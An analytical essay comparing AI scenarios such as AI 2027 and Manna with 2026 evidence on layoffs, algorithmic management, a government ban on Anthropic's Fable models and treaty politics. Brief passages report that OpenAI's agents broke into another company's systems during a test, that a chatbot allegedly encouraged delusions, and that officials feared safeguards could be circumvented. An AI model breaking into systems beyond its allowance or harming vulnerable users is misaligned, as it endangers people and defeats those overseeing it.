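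Whether the younger sister catches up depends on what happens after her first job. In July, Heck (*Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, 2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the debate was almost entirely about whether AI would automate jobs or assist with them, and that career pathways were missing from it. The nearest research is on people who graduate in recessions. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), followed Canadian men for up to ten years after college. A typical recession initially cut their earnings by about 9%, but the loss halved within five years and disappeared by ten, largely because they moved to better employers. Employers start hiring again after a recession, but if AI keeps entry-level jobs scarce permanently, those moves may never become available, and recovery within ten years would be the best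 case.

### What a layoff does to a family

Most research on families starts with a layoff, because a layoff has a date and researchers can compare the years before and after it. The classic study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), in which Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986. They compared people who left an employer after at least six years, while it was cutting a large part of its workforce, with similar people who kept their jobs. Focusing on mass layoffs mostly excluded people fired for poor work.

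Five years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. For a clerk on $60,000, that is a loss of $15,000 a year, long after the eight weeks' notice ended. Their earnings had started falling about three years before they left, which fits the Larkfield clerk's last months at work.

The Citrini memo's product manager takes a 75% loss, three times the lasting 25% loss in Pennsylvania. If 300,000 people like her each lost 25%, their combined loss would be $13.5 billion a year rather than $40.5 billion.

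How much workers lose in a layoff depends heavily on when it happens. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) adds up American men's losses over the twenty years after a mass layoff. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. This supports one of the worker stories' better ideas, that losing a job when many others are losing theirs is much worse than losing it alone. Lara and her colleagues are a fair picture of people laid off when unemployment is high.

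As of early 2026, the labour market looked more like the first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* gives the latest official figure. Long-tenured workers are those who had held the lost job for at least three years. More than a third were not working, though some of them will have retired or stopped looking.

A layoff can also shorten a life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50 to 100% higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15% higher. They estimated that a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. The risk to one household is still small. If 3 men in 1,000 would normally die in a year, a 50 to 100% rise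 means between 4.5 and 6. One family's story could not show this increase, because in nearly all families nobody dies, and where somebody does, no one can tell whether the layoff was the reason.

The evidence about children is less settled. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, in *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (2008), compared Canadian children whose fathers lost work when a firm closed with children whose fathers had earned the same and kept their jobs. The children of displaced fathers earned about 9% less as adults, and those from the poorest families accounted for most of the gap. But Hilger, in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (2016), used records of 7 million American fathers' layoffs to compare children whose fathers were laid off before the children reached college age with those whose fathers were laid off just after. Layoffs reduced family income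 sharply but reduced college attendance and early earnings only slightly. The results may differ because Canada in 1982 was unusual, or because the damage comes through something other than college. The story that a parent's layoff ruins a child's prospects has some support, mostly for families that were already poor.

This research leaves a large gap when applied to AI. The harms it measures come from losing a job after years in it, while employers exposed to AI have so far mostly cut hiring rather than laid people off. If layoffs become common, the Pennsylvania results will be a reasonable starting guess for the clerk, but they describe long-serving workers around a deep industrial recession, and the deaths were among men. Women do more of the AI-exposed work at every age, and in the payroll data young women's employment has fallen more steeply than young men's.

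These studies also provide little evidence about *AI 2027*'s line that people are "happy to be replaced". The displaced workers in Pennsylvania weren't happy, on any reasonable reading, but no government was paying them a comfortable income. The mortality result makes it risky to assume that money would fix everything, but it can't show how much the money would help.

### Towns that recovered without their workers

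The best evidence about places comes from trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how exposed each was to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, based on what its factories made. To separate China's effect from other possible causes of decline in local industries, they used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries.

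They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to the imports. In the places hit hardest, unemployment rose and wages fell, including for people who had never worked in a factory. Few residents moved away. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per person. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), the same economists found fewer marriages and births where the imports eliminated men's jobs, and more children living in poor single-parent homes.

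*Places versus People* (2025), a sequel by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues, used records that follow individual workers to 2019. Employment in the affected places had more than recovered after 2010, but mostly because young people and immigrants took new jobs in shops, hospitals and schools. The former factory workers largely stayed where they were and never fully made up their losses. In 2019, an official looking at a town's total employment could rightly have called it a success, while a laid-off machinist in the same town could rightly have disagreed. This is the clearest measured case of the conclusion depending on whether one looks at a place or at its workers.

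In the payroll data, employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. This pattern fits the Citrini memo, which placed the trouble in San Francisco and Seattle, better than it fits a repeat of the factory-town losses. Big cities have more kinds of employers to hire displaced workers. A small town with one large claims office would be more like a furniture town in 2001, but a hiring freeze would reduce its jobs over years, with no closing day for reporters to cover.

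### Scanners, apps and suggested replies

Parts of version 1.0 of the management software in *Manna* now exist. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American firms used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, as did 79% of firms in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that tracks working hours, so most workers at these firms have nothing like the voice in a headset that directs workers in *Manna*.

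Warehouses are the closest match in the record. In 2019 *The Verge* published documents in which a lawyer for Amazon described how the company measured each worker's rate and time off task at a Baltimore warehouse. The system generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although Amazon said supervisors could override it. In about a year the warehouse dismissed roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time workers for low productivity. The system matches versions 3.0 and 4.0 combined, except for the override, so how close the match is depends on how often supervisors used it.

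Brain didn't foresee the injuries, and Jacob mops and stacks for years under Manna without getting hurt. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff reported in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that the company's own researchers had linked speed to injuries. Amazon rejected the report as misleading.

In *Manna*, competition pushes every employer towards the same regime, but real delivery companies manage their workers differently. Griesbach, Reich and colleagues surveyed 955 couriers and shoppers for *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (2019) and found that Instacart controlled its workers' time and movements much more tightly than its rivals did. Firms in the same business, with similar technology, evidently had some choice in how they managed workers.

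The shared blacklist, which does the most damage in the story, exists in only a few parts of the economy. American trucking companies have long exchanged reports on former drivers through a background-check firm. Nothing similar covers shop or restaurant work, so a person fired by one company's software can usually still apply to another company.

Office software has had better results. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them, in stages, a program that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the program resolved 15% more problems an hour, and newer and less skilled agents improved by about 30%. Newer agents also became less likely to quit. This is consistent with Jacob quite liking the headset at first. For surveillance alone, Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples in *A Meta-Analysis of the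 Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring* (2022) and found no improvement in performance and slightly more stress.

Customer support is also one of the occupations in which economists studying payroll data now find fewer young workers. This is uncomfortably close to what happens at Burger-G, where software first guides the staff and later replaces them. But the support agents and the workers in the payroll data are different people at different firms, so it is only a suspicion that one step leads to the other. A study that tracked hiring at a single company after it introduced suggested replies would help test this.

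In the table, "confirmed" means that researchers or documents have shown the dynamic at work somewhere, whether or not AI caused it.

| Dynamic | Story that showed it | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners suffer first | *AI 2027*; *The Big Drift* | Exposed jobs for ages 22–25 are 19% short in one large payroll sample | Confirmed for some offices; AI's share undecided |
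| AI mainly hurts people by dismissing them | *Manna*; *Lay-offs* | Young workers leave exposed jobs less often than before; hiring fell | Contradicted so far |
| Layoffs and lost spending feed each other until the economy slumps | Citrini memo | Payroll employment was still growing in June 2026 | Not seen so far; undecided for 2028 |
| A displaced professional loses most of her pay | Citrini memo | Typical lasting loss of about 25% after mass layoffs | Loss confirmed; 75% contradicted as typical |
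| Losing work is worse when others lose it too | *Manna*; *Lay-offs* | Lifetime losses double when unemployment is high | Confirmed |
| People are content once someone pays them | *AI 2027* | Lower earnings and more deaths after past layoffs, without generous payments | Undecided |
| Damage gathers in particular places | Citrini memo | Lasting harm from Chinese imports; AI's largest falls in the West and Northeast | Confirmed for trade; undecided for AI |
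| Software sets the pace and dismisses the slow | *Manna* | Amazon's Baltimore warehouse did both, with a human override | Confirmed |
| Shared records shut workers out everywhere | *Manna* | Common in trucking, with no general equivalent | Contradicted for most jobs |
| Pay falls for those who keep working | *Manna*; Citrini memo | One study finds slower wage growth, another little change in base pay | Undecided |

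## Bargaining and public consent compared with the record

Most of the government scenes in *AI 2027* would be secret if they happened, so outsiders can rarely check them. But between May and November 2026, American officials and AI companies did some of their bargaining in public, and several episodes resemble scenes in the scenarios.

### Eighteen days without Fable

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it because he didn't like "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The worry was that the order might slow American companies competing with China, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Trump signed a new version on 2 June. A critic quoted in *Trump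 Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* thought the only major change was a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

In *AI 2027*, advisers from the tech industry talk the President out of nationalising OpenBrain. The real calls were about something much smaller, but similar people seem to have had a similar effect. The calls were also less secret than the scenario would suggest, since reporters had described them by the day Trump signed.

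The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a mandatory licence. Nobody has to tell the public where the threshold is or which models have crossed it. The critic of the order also objected to this, arguing that the public and the companies' own staff had a right to know how the system worked.

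On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week, while Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, was open only to selected organisations. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

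The department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June. It ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). When Anthropic announced the models' return, it promised to let federal reviewers test future models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about a government that could turn off its products.

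OpenAI had a similar experience. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to this becoming "the long-term default".

The order doesn't require a licence, but the Commerce Department can act under separate export-control powers, so a company can decline the voluntary review and still lose its product days after launch. Two think tanks with very different politics concluded that this was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined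 to publish it.

It is debatable whether officials really feared Fable. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the ban may have been part of that feud. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later make it less likely that a grudge against Anthropic was the only motive, but they don't rule it out.

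*AI 2027* correctly predicted early government access, hacking as the main concern, and officials who prefer informal pressure to legislation. It didn't predict what happened in June 2026, when a government withdrew a model that customers had been using for a few days. In the scenario, the company keeps its best model in-house, and the public doesn't know what that model can do.

*Europe 2031* predicted that Europeans would be cut off, but set the date three years too late. The executive order does not count as a correct prediction because, according to the summary *AI calls for the most ambitious political agenda*, it comes before August 2026, when the story's speculative part begins.

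A household would have seen very little of this. If the Larkfield clerk's employer had been processing its insurance claims with Fable, the tool would have become unavailable on a Friday and returned eighteen days later. Her manager would probably have asked her to work overtime in the meantime, and she would have had no way of knowing that her work was briefly needed again because of a dispute about jailbreaks.

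### A letter and a leaked bill

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI 2027* limits dissent to one whistleblower and a leaked memo, and omits the possibility that so many employees would sign their names.

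The signatories were still insiders. They may have spoken in the interests of people like the clerk, but they knew about automated AI research because they worked close to it, and governments listened to them for the same reason.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating a draft AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

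In June, the Commerce Department got Fable taken offline with a directive that Anthropic received on a Friday afternoon. Under the bill's court requirement, officials would have had to persuade a judge first. The requirement would protect companies from arbitrary bans, which is a reasonable goal, but it would also delay justified ones. People who remember the June dispute mainly as government overreach will probably like the clause better than people who think Fable should have stayed offline.

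The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the draft leaked, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. So people outside the negotiation did change a company's draft, but they were mostly professional advocates and could do so only because somebody had leaked it. None of the scenarios gives much space to this ordinary form of elite bargaining, in which a company drafts the law it wants.

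### Where residents could say no

State laws matter to the public partly because people outside the industry have had the most success in states and towns. In Tucson, Arizona, a developer wanted the city to annex land for a large data centre, Project Blue, so that the city could supply it with water. Residents packed the public meetings, and in August 2025 the council voted unanimously against annexation. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped plans for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing local feedback.

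These decisions affected the projects more than the pace of AI development. Project Blue's developer continued the project outside the city limits with a cooling design that needs much less water, and Microsoft started looking for another site in the same part of Wisconsin. Suppose a company plans to double its computing capacity in a year, from 6 gigawatts to 12, and local opposition blocks a tenth of the new capacity. The company ends the year with 11.4 gigawatts and, if it keeps growing at the same rate, reaches 12 gigawatts $365 \times \log_2(12/11.4) \approx 27$ days late. Residents can protect their water supply this way, but they would have to block far more than a tenth of new capacity to delay superintelligence by a year.

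Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, suggests that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres, voters should ask whether the politician has a vision of where everything ends up, and whether it is as good as Plan A. That is a fair question for a presidential candidate, but a Tucson resident worried about water in a desert doesn't need a view about 2040 to make a complete argument against a data centre.

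Courts are another route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to the age-specific protections it has built. In November, California sued over an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

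These cases are at an early stage, so nobody can say what they will change. They matter for legitimacy because a family with no contacts in Washington can complain to a state official, who can make a company answer in court. State prosecutors have no role in the plot of *AI 2027*, even though its fictional company releases an AI that a tenth of Americans consider a close friend. That looks like an omission, at least in the years before events speed up, though a lawsuit that takes three years to reach trial wouldn't have helped anyone between October and December 2027.

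Polls have had less visible effect. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. A year later the President signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licence. The export controls then added some of the government control that people wanted, but this hardly seems a response to public opinion, since officials neither consulted the public nor published their rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

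Public support may also be too shallow to force change. In Battiston's survey, far more people said they would sign a petition than actually signed one. Stopping Project Blue required residents who were willing to spend an evening at a council meeting.

Americans could vote in the elections of 3 November 2026, while these events were under way. Before the vote, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that favours stronger ones. Spending on that scale suggests that companies expect Congress to matter. But the President who signed the June order wasn't on the ballot, and voters could not decide whether the framework would be published. A vote for a representative also covers prices, immigration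 and the candidate's other positions, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of consent to any particular AI policy.

### A deal that fails at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam considers when leaders need the public's agreement. He describes leaders in an international negotiation as bargaining at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home who can block the result. He calls the set of agreements that would not be blocked at home a country's win-set. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

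Suppose America is eight months ahead of China in AI, and the two governments are negotiating a slowdown that would let China catch up partway. They disagree only about how much of the lead America keeps. The American President would accept keeping two months or more. China's leader and the officials whose support he needs would let America keep four months at most. The treaty also needs the votes of 67 of the 100 senators. The third column shows how many senators would vote for the treaty if it came with payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI. All the figures are invented.

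| Lead America keeps | Senators in favour | In favour with payments to workers | Acceptable in Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 45 | 55 | Yes |
| 3 months | 52 | 62 | Yes |
| 4 months | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| 5 months | 67 | 77 | No |

The two leaders sincerely agree on three months, but the treaty gets 52 Senate votes, 15 short of passing. The Senate would accept five months, but Beijing won't. Without payments to displaced workers, no treaty can pass, even though the leaders agree. With the payments, a four-month treaty gets 70 votes and Beijing accepts it. Support for displaced workers, which looked like a domestic matter, therefore determines whether there is an agreement with China.

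Putnam also noticed that a difficult legislature can strengthen a negotiator. The President can truthfully tell Beijing that the Senate will never accept three months, and so get four. This stops working if the Senate insists on five.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes much the same objection to Plan A. The terms that would attract China, access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verifying compliance doesn't help if no terms are acceptable to both sides. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that such terms would be hard to find, but replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed.

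Public consent matters in other countries too. In Plan A, China builds data centres in Canada, where America could easily destroy them if the deal broke down. Kyle Corbitt, a reader quoted by thezvi, couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing this, however good the economics. thezvi doesn't consider it an especially hard part of the plan.

Corbitt is probably closer to the truth, because Tucson's council turned down an American developer over water, and nobody was proposing the site as a military target.

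Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a way to widen domestic support for an AI slowdown. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to slowing down. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to be met, while people who are worried could accept because they expect them to be met. thezvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

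Approval at home, in Putnam's sense, can mean that nobody powerful enough to wreck an agreement tries to, even without a formal vote. In May 2026 a few technology leaders, but not voters, apparently had that power over the executive order. Leaders can also avoid seeking approval at home. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the public celebrates a decoy treaty while the real terms stay secret. A President could also make an agreement with China without the Senate, but a successor could drop it, and Plan A has to last through at least two presidential elections.

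### The critique the authors paid for

*Selective Optimism*, by Richard Ngo, who worked on Plan A, makes the best-argued objection to the plan's politics. Ngo consulted part-time for the AI Futures Project for a year, and the project paid for the piece, which appeared alongside the scenario in July 2026 without the team reviewing it first. These ties may have made the criticism milder, but the payment also shows that the team was willing to fund disagreement.

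Ngo calls Plan A an optimistic forecast, halfway between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't tell whether an event in it is desired, merely expected, or included for realism. The most important example is the handover to AI. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover follows in 2040. Ngo argues that even if experts were confident by then, most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change so quickly. A coordinated handover would also leave the decision to international regulators, even though citizens of different countries might want different amounts of AI influence.

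The American election calendar supports this. Between the start of 2038 and the start of 2040, voters would have one national election, for Congress. They wouldn't choose a President until November 2040, possibly after the handover.

Ngo also thinks the scenario exaggerates the race with China. Well before superintelligence, AI would disrupt politics inside both countries and make their leaders cautious. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them as social media companies did, and Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. China's leaders fear losing control of their own population. Ngo points out that during the Cold War, America was often more preoccupied with conflicts over issues such as civil rights than with competing against the Soviet Union. If people keep describing AI as a race, they may make it one. Ngo would rather build a treaty on existing domestic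 rules, because a deal imposed from the top could help leaders consolidate power at home.

The events of 2026 support both sides. Fear of China helped weaken the May order, which fits a race story. But weeks later the same government disrupted one of its own leading companies, which is hard to explain if staying ahead of China outweighed everything else. The main conflicts were between officials and a company, and between factions inside the administration, not between the parties, as Ngo expects.

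According to thezvi, Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk about AI as a race, so a scenario has to acknowledge this. This is a good reason to include the race as an obstacle, but companies helped create this way of talking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI War". A scenario that adopts this language to reach policymakers may also strengthen it.

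According to thezvi, the plan's authors would also prefer a slower handover. The disagreement is about whether that is achievable, and therefore about how fast AI will improve. Ngo expects control over AI to become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military within 10 to 20 years, which leaves time for several elections. As evidence, Ngo points out that AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one.

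Sarah Weiler made a similar objection to *Europe 2031* in July. The scenario's main remedy is to build many more data centres in Europe to give it some leverage. Weiler argues that this treats the race as inevitable and assumes the best Europe can do is finish near the front. It also assumes the conflict is between countries, when it might be between a few very powerful companies and everyone else. Data centres on European soil might not protect Europe from American pressure if American companies still supply the models, and building them quickly could weaken environmental and labour standards.

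A commenter answered that the story is a fire alarm and shouldn't have to meet the standard of a fire-safety report. The commenter also quoted the authors, who defend their narrow focus by saying that leverage has to come first. Weiler accepted much of this but replied that means and ends are hard to separate. If the data centres speed up AI development or enrich the companies that Europe wants to restrain, Europe may gain leverage but face a harder problem. This seems right, and the people living beside the data centres would be among the first to notice the downsides.

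### Thirty days before a release that never comes

The AI Futures Project answers concerns about public consent mainly by pointing to transparency. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A would let a "cadre of elites" decide which research to permit. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team replies that AI companies would have to publish their research, so anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban, and that more companies and countries would have advanced AI. The team argues that governments already have the powers Krier fears, such as export controls. Officials can block a model today without the public seeing how they decided or whether rival models were just as dangerous.

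The Fable ban fits that description closely, and publishing the evidence would have helped people judge it, but would not have given them a say in it. The Larkfield clerk could have read every document about the agent in February and still had no vote on its release. Krier also doubts that China's public could see what its regulators were doing, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on both countries. In the discussion below the reply, Larsen wrote that full research transparency isn't essential to Plan A and that weaker versions would also work. If so, negotiators could bargain away the public's main role in the plan.

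Tucson's council rejected Project Blue about two months after the project became widely known. The public in *AI 2027* has about as long between the leak and the point of no return, so speed alone doesn't explain why the public has so little influence. Tucson's residents succeeded because the developer needed something from the city, so a vote was already scheduled. OpenBrain needs nothing from the public in those two months, and the Commerce Department needed nothing from the public in June.

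Secrecy makes this worse. Fable's disappearance was visible to everyone, so customers, journalists and think tanks could argue about the ban within hours. If a company uses a model only for its own research, the public won't notice whether officials approve it, restrict it or never hear of it. The June order doesn't fix this. It lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but the 30 days of access come before a planned release to trusted partners. In *AI 2027*, Britain's agreement with OpenBrain has the same flaw. Under the real order, OpenBrain could keep Agent-2 in-house indefinitely, and the 30 days would never begin.
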